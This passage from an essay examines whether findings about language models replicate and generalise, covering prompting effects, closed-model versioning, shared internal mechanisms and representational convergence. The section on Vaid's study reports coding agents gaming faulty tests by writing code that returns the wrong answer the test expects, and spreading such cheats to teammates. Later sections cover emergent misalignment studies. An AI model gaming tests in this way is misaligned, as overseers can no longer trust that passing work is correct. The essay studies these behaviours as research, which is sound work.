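Some findings disappear when researchers repeat the experiment on newer models. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question improved accuracy by an average of about 36% across 17 models. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff tested the same phrase on six later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3, and found an average improvement of zero on 750 reasoning tasks that they had checked by hand.

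They suspect that newer models reason in steps without being asked. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 often didn't do so and still showed no significant gain. They also used different tasks from the original study, so the change in tasks may have mattered as well as the change in models.

The effects of three other prompts also failed to reappear: telling the model that it is an expert, telling it that the answer matters to the user's career, and describing the user as uneducated, which was supposed to make answers worse. The claim about careers was weak from the start. The advertised relative improvement was 115%, but Vaugrante and colleagues calculated from the published results that the average over all the emotional phrases was under 3%.

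The fifth technique, repeating the question before the model answers, helped both Llama 3 models and none of the other four. The original study did report gains for GPT-3.5, but they averaged only 2.7 percentage points. If GPT-3.5 gets about 80% of the tasks right, a simple comparison of two scores on 750 tasks would detect a gain of that size only about one time in four. Failing to reproduce an improvement of 36% is good evidence that the effect depends on the model or the tasks, but failing to detect a gain this small is weak evidence.

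Human-like mistakes can disappear in the same way, so a bias measured in one generation of models is a poor basis for predicting how the next will behave. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported in 2023 that intuitive reasoning biases had emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT. Vaugrante and colleagues tested recent models on questions of the same type, in which the obvious answer is wrong, and the models answered almost all of them correctly.

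Two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same models. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, describe their side of such a dispute. Dentella's team had asked two GPT-3 models whether individual sentences were grammatical, and the models were right 59% and 56% of the time. Hu and colleagues instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in matched pairs, and reported nearly perfect results. When Leivada and colleagues used those probabilities to classify single sentences, accuracy fell to 60% and 58%. Matched pairs control for rare words, which make a sentence improbable even if it is grammatical, so the two methods measure different things. If researchers repeat an experiment on a new model and also change the method, they can't tell which change caused a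 different result.

Getting the same result in many models can also be misleading. Lin cites a study in which language models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If many models tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states, a test made up only of statements about being outgoing would make them all look extroverted. Lin applies the same warning to claims that models have a theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know or believe. Before repeating a theory-of-mind test on more models, researchers need evidence that it measures this ability in the first one.

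### Twenty thousand agents and six models

A study's size can make it look more general than it is. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models. Each agent was one session in which a model used tools to work on a programming problem. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agent could report the fault, or it could break its instructions and cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

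Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of the agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. These differences are large and come from hundreds of agents, so the effect on gpt-5.6-luna is beyond reasonable doubt for problems of this kind.

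At least 16,129 of the 20,111 agents ran on that one model. As the earlier standard-error calculation showed, we learn nothing more about differences between models by collecting extra answers from one of them. For a claim about models in general, the sample is six commercial models, or eight models with the two small open ones that Vaid also tested. The five commercial models from OpenAI and the two open models all cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The sixth commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, did not, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

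| Claim | Number that supports it |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat makes gpt-5.6-luna cheat more | Hundreds of agents in each comparison |
| Claude Opus 5.5 rarely or never copies such a cheat | 84 agents, none of which cheated |
| An accepted cheat makes most models cheat more | 7 of 8 models |
| The effect appears in models from most developers | 3 of 4 developers |

The eight models weren't a random sample, and the OpenAI models probably share much of their training. Even with a random sample, seven out of eight would be compatible with a true share from 47% to over 99%.

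Pooling the results can hide the exception. Vaid combined the experiments in two ways, one of which averages a ratio that can't be calculated from zeros, so it left out any model that never cheated, whether or not a cheat was in view. This is a common statistical practice, and Vaid had planned it in advance, but it removes the sort of model that contradicts the general claim.

The number of problems matters as well. The largest experiment had 9,167 agents in networks of 256, counting each agent again in every round, but it provides evidence about only two programming problems. On one problem, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour and reached 30% of agents when nobody posted a warning. On the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

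Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and set-ups, but they show that a result from one Claude model isn't enough to conclude that Claude models in general resist copying cheats. Vaid suggests that differences in post-training may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 stood out, but outsiders can't test this without knowing how its developer trained it.

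### Why failed repetitions are hard to read in commercial products

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, describe three kinds of problem with closed products. Three members of the team had also run the comparison of Transformer, Mamba and RWKV networks described earlier.

The *versioning problem* is that a product can change while its name stays the same. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on one test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Some products also adapt to a user's past conversations, and even a fixed model can behave differently on other hardware or after its provider compresses the weights.

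The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a product's behaviour comes from its language model or from something the provider has added. The provider may add hidden instructions, web search, a calculator, output filters or a reasoning stage that users can't see. A correct answer to an arithmetic question may have come from the calculator, and a refusal may mean that a filter blocked an answer the model would have given.

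The third difficulty, the *information restriction problem*, is that closed products usually provide only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test a model's grasp of the physical world, a researcher would compare the probabilities it gives to "leaves", which would work, and "water", which wouldn't. The model's most probable word may be neither of these, so the text alone won't show which of the two has the higher probability. Asking the model which word is more sensible is a different test, and it tends to favour larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

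Suppose a researcher found last year that an assistant recommended whichever restaurant was named first, and this year she finds no such preference. The developer may have retrained the model, added an instruction to weigh options equally, or let the assistant draw on her earlier chats. The original result may also have been a fluke. If she had downloaded the model's weights, she could run last year's model again and rule out several of these explanations in an afternoon.

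Michaelov and colleagues summarise which conclusions each type of model can support:

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the versioning problem is solved | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the versioning and credit assignment problems are solved | Yes |
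| Explain behaviour by studying behaviour | Only if all three problems are solved | Yes |
| Explain behaviour by studying internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes, though it may also require the training data or code |

A "yes" in the last column means a reliable result for the tested model only.

### What researchers can do when they must study closed products

Michaelov and colleagues recommend using open-weight models wherever possible. They argue that reported scores alone don't justify choosing closed products for having the most advanced abilities, because the comparisons behind those scores are unreliable. They also respond to concerns about the expense of running large open models, noting that hosting services have become cheaper and that some research facilities offer free access to models' internal activity.

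The first reply doesn't settle the matter, because small open models may behave differently from large commercial ones. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns against assuming that safety research on the small models will always apply to the large ones. For example, a team that had fine-tuned only the smaller open models on insecure code could easily have missed emergent misalignment, which was clear in GPT-4o and stronger in GPT-4.1.

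When a study is about the product itself, as in an audit of a popular assistant, the product's filters and hidden instructions belong in the study because users encounter them too. The conclusion then applies to that product during the period when it was tested.

For other purposes, researchers can reduce the problems but not remove them. They can request a dated version where the provider offers one, as Vaid did. Argyle and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model, the date, the means of access, all settings and the full prompts. Michaelov and colleagues add that later readers can at least use a date and version to tell when they should not expect the same behaviour. They would like providers to keep old versions available for a reasonable period and guarantee that they stay unchanged, but knew of no provider that did both.

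A researcher can also run every experiment on a stored open-weight model alongside the commercial one. If she later repeats an experiment and only the commercial model's result changes, the cause is probably a change in that model rather than in her prompts or scoring. If both results change, she should first check whether her own procedure differed.

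## Whether shared internal mechanisms support the inference

A researcher who has a model's weights can also look for the internal mechanism behind a behaviour. Suppose she traces the preference for the first-named restaurant to a few of the model's components. She has to decide what would count as matching components in another model, but if she finds them, she has more reason to expect the two models to agree on prompts she hasn't tried than if she had only compared their answers.

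### Five kinds of correspondence

Each attention layer of a Transformer contains several *heads*, and each head calculates its own relevance scores for the earlier tokens. Trott imagines reviewing a paper in which two heads in layer 4 of a small Pythia model connect adjectives to their nouns, such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to make these connections after retraining with another seed. Trott proposes five other ways components of two models might correspond.

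| Kind | What the two components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Switching off either head makes its model mix up which adjective belongs to which noun |
| Developmental | When they emerge in training | Both heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are | Both heads are halfway through their model's layers |
| Relational | How they interact with other parts | Both heads use the output of a head that attends to the preceding word |
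| Configurational | Where their weights lie among all possible settings | The weights of both heads fall in the same region of this "weight space" |

Trott regards a shared function as the minimum and the other four as further evidence. The best candidates so far for a shared mechanism are *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help predict that the token that followed it then will come next. Researchers have found them in Transformers of many sizes, at similar depths and points in training, and always working with a head that attends to the preceding token. Trott knows of no study that compares where their weights lie.

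Most of these comparisons are hard to make between architectures. Mamba-2 has no attention heads, so a claim about heads in the middle layers doesn't apply to it. But its small convolution might do what a head attending to the preceding token does in a Transformer. To find out, a researcher would have to disable each component and compare the effects on behaviour.

### Heads that attend to the preceding word

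Trott tested two of the five kinds, time of emergence and position, on heads that attend to the preceding token. The test covered nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Every network read sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in its training. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h was

R(h) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to the preceding token when processing token i, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that attends only to the preceding token scores 1.

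High scores appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 at all four sizes, after about 2 billion tokens of text. Trott then compared how attention rose over training in every pair of networks. The average correlation was 0.99 for pairs of the same size and 0.95 for pairs of different sizes. In larger networks the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores.

These correlations measure timing only roughly. If one network went from no such attention to full attention at step 512 and another did so at step 1,000, the next checkpoint, their correlation would still be about 0.87. The results therefore show that the heads emerged at about the same checkpoint, but they could have emerged hundreds of steps apart.

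The position of the strongest heads varied more. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, they showed only some tendency to be in the middle layers.

All 36 networks were Transformers of one design, trained on the same collection of text. The test therefore shows which results hold when the seed or size changes, but not whether they hold for other data or architectures. Trott also measured only where the heads attend. Researchers would have to switch the heads off to tell whether they do the same job in each network, which is the one correspondence that Trott considers necessary.

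### Universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper on networks that process images, proposed the much broader claim that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, and called this *universality*. A feature is a unit, or combination of units, that responds to something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. A circuit is a group of features and the weights that connect them.

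The best example of a shared mechanism in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is a family of curve detectors in the network InceptionV1. As a picture of a curve was rotated, one detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle took over. Units with weights set by hand to detect curves behaved much like the originals. Similar detectors also appeared in three other convolutional designs, and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

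Olah and colleagues called this evidence "anecdotal" and the claim speculative. They warned that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so correlated units in two networks don't necessarily detect the same thing. Finding the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, over several layers of many networks would be better evidence. Curves are useful for almost any task with pictures, so even if curve detectors are universal, more complex features might not be.

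Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become more capable, their representations as a whole converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the networks differ in architecture, objective and type of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the things that produced both.

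Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect different networks to develop similar representations. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, which leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available representation, whatever their architecture. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

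They also prove convergence in an idealised case. Suppose a network represents two things as similar to the extent that they occur together more often than chance would predict. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, pictures occur together as often as the matching descriptions do. A network trained on pictures and one trained on text would therefore learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues accept that the proof doesn't strictly hold when information is lost. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase the agreement between language and vision models.

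Huh and colleagues measured agreement with *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each of about 1,000 captioned pictures, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly to its caption. The score is the average share of these neighbours that match. It rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16, or 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would produce about 0.1 matches, so the agreement is real, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference.

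Agreement between networks trained on the same type of data is more relevant to generalising from one language model to another. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. The models that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. This gives some support for generalising between capable models of different designs, but Huh and colleagues note that the similarity could also arise because developers share habits and hardware. If it does, a network built in a new way might not resemble these models.

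### How similarity scores can mislead

Since then, researchers have disputed how much of the convergence comes from the way it is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two problems. Some popular measures give higher scores to networks with more units per layer, even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance. Larger models tend to have both more units and more layers, so their scores would rise even without convergence.

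Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems as follows:

1. They calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. They shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, then find the highest score again.
3. They repeat the shuffling many times and set a threshold, t, that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. They calculate the corrected score, (observed score − t)/(1 − t), and replace any negative result with zero.

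For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. With a common measure that depends on the similarities between all the items, the correction lowered the correlation between the score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. With mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement.

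*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that ignores exact distances, while the other measure is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts how many links two models share. This agreement also increased with the models' capacity, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, agreement weakened both locally and globally. More capable models thus agree more on which items are related, but much less on how far apart they are.

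In another test, *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between image and text models about each item's single nearest neighbour fell by a factor of 50 as the number of items grew. A small collection might contain only two dogs, so any model that recognises dogs will pair them. In a large one, the models would have to pick the same dog out of thousands as the most similar, and they mostly don't. The original scores may therefore reflect agreement about broad categories such as "dog". But agreement between models trained on the same type of data fell by at most a factor of two, even when the models came from different families, so this criticism weakens comparisons between two language models much less.

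There are also philosophical objections. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks have similar representations but denies that these converge on reality, because reality is not itself a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured similarity may come from spurious correlations. A researcher who wants to predict one network's behaviour from another's can ignore the question about reality, because she only needs the networks to resemble each other. But a similarity score doesn't show whether the shared part of the representation affects the behaviour she wants to predict. To find out, she has to change the internal activity and check whether that behaviour changes.

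### Carrying a direction between model families

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used. The models then often included code in answers to questions that didn't call for it.

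For each model, Syed recorded the activity in the final layer on 115 prompts, before and after this training. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, v, known as a *direction*. While the retrained model processed a prompt, he subtracted a multiple of v from its activity h:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength of the change. He then counted how many of the 115 answers contained code. To use a direction in another family, he first fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's.

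| Model | Answers with code before the change | With the model's own direction | With the most effective direction from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 | 32 | 27 (from Gemma) |
| Llama | 83 (79 in the second test) | 32 | 33 (from Qwen) |
| Ministral | 55 | 17 | 30 (from Qwen) |
| Gemma | 49 | 28 | 49 (no effect) |

Six of the 12 possible transfers between families reduced the number of answers containing code by 13 to 46. The other six, including all three into Gemma, had almost no effect. Gemma's direction worked in each of the other models, while Llama's worked in none.

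As controls, Syed repeated each successful change with a random direction of the same length, a direction at right angles to the real one, and one from the wrong layer or model. A direction passed a control if the control had less than half its effect. Qwen, Llama and Ministral passed all the controls with their own directions. Gemma failed the random control with one seed and passed it with three others. All six transfers between families failed because a random direction had at least half the effect of the transferred one.

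The transferred directions probably reduced the code because of the size of the change they made. In Llama, a random direction of the same length as Llama's own had almost no effect, but a random direction of the same length as the one transferred from Qwen greatly reduced the code. If the transferred directions were much longer than the models' own, they may have disrupted whatever the model was doing. This would also explain why Gemma's direction reduced the code in Qwen's answers more than Qwen's own did. Without the random control, the effect of the transferred directions would have looked like strong evidence of a shared mechanism.

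The study doesn't show that the families use different mechanisms either. The linear maps were based on only 115 prompts, while each model's activity consists of over a thousand numbers, so the maps may have been too inaccurate to transfer a direction that the models do share. Syed also tested whether a transferred direction could distinguish a model's activity before and after training on insecure code. Accuracy was between 72% and 93% for 11 of the 12 pairs. It was 23% from Qwen to Gemma, although the paper states that all 12 were better than chance. The other two results for transfers into Gemma were very uncertain.

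The study has several other limitations. Unrequested code is a narrow measure of misbehaviour, since a model could give harmful advice without writing any. The smallest successful reduction, from 82 to 69 in Llama, is not much larger than the variation between runs, since Llama's count before any change ranged from 72 to 83. Syed also trained a Qwen model on secure code and detected no direction. He takes this to show that the directions come from the insecure content, but the result would be the same if the secure training had hardly changed the model. All four model families are Transformers, so even a successful transfer between them would not have shown that a direction carries over to a state-space model.

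### Three versions of one model

Evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger when the models were trained from the same starting model. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. All three then gave harmful answers on other subjects.

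To find the heads involved, Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from a retrained model into the original. They ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original's activity in the direction associated with harmful answers. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of heads in all three would have been about 0.001.

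They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training | Harmful answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

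The top five heads contribute to the behaviour, although the medical model still gave many harmful answers without their changed output. Replacing that output left the answers just as coherent, so the replacement had not simply broken the models.

Haseeb and Tahir also exchanged the outputs of the three shared heads between models. They measured how much each model favoured a harmful answer over a harmless one, rather than having the models write answers. On average, outputs from another model's heads restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own. This is evidence that the heads share a function as well as a position, but the test used only nine prompts, with answers that the medical model had written.

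The three models started from the same trained weights, so head 1 of layer 21 had already learned the same things in each. There is no reason to expect a model trained from another seed to use that head. The results support a prediction about another copy of this Qwen model, such as one trained on bad legal advice, but give little reason to expect the same heads to matter in a Llama model.

### Similar representations and different behaviour

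Sharing part of a representation doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) used short passages to compare how models represent 21 emotional states, such as calm, guilty and hostile. Jeong measured how similar each model's representations were for all 210 pairs of states, then correlated these similarities between models, much as Mehrer and colleagues had done with images. For assistants from five model families, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

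Two of these assistants, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, had a correlation of 0.81 but behaved very differently when a user kept insisting on a wrong answer. Qwen gave up its correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. Llama was also better at following rules about format, averaging 0.85 out of 1 against Qwen's 0.61. Jeong concludes that such differences arise in later processing that uses the shared representation.

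This example covers only one pair of models, and the format scores come from just eight tasks for Llama and six for Qwen. There was also little reason to expect the arrangement of emotions to determine whether a model gives in to a user. A stronger test would first show that changing the emotion representation in one model changes this behaviour, then check whether the same change has the same effect in the other. Still, the example shows why a high similarity score on one subject is a poor basis for predicting behaviour on another.

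Jeong's claim of a common geometry leaves out a sixth family, represented by the small Gemma-3 1B, which fitted less well. Before post-training, this model's correlation with every other model was only about 0.2, and it was no higher with its own post-trained version. Jeong attributes this to an immature representation. For the other five families, Jeong can't tell whether the similarity comes from the training objective, overlapping training text or the way people write about emotions.

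The measurement procedure mattered even more than the model. In another version of the experiment, models wrote stories about the emotions instead of reading passages. Changing settings such as the number of stories and the layer recorded produced two sets of similarities for the same model that barely correlated (0.02 for Mistral and 0.03 for Llama 3.1). The correlation between two different models was far higher when Jeong used the same procedure for both. Researchers who compare results from separate studies could therefore mistake a difference in procedure for a difference between models.

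Two networks might also behave alike for different reasons. Suppose one model favours the first-named restaurant because an attention head attends to the name right after the question, while another gives extra weight to anything near the start of the prompt. On short prompts they would give the same answers. If three paragraphs of unrelated text came before the question, the first model would keep its preference and the second might lose it. A researcher who knew both mechanisms could predict this difference.
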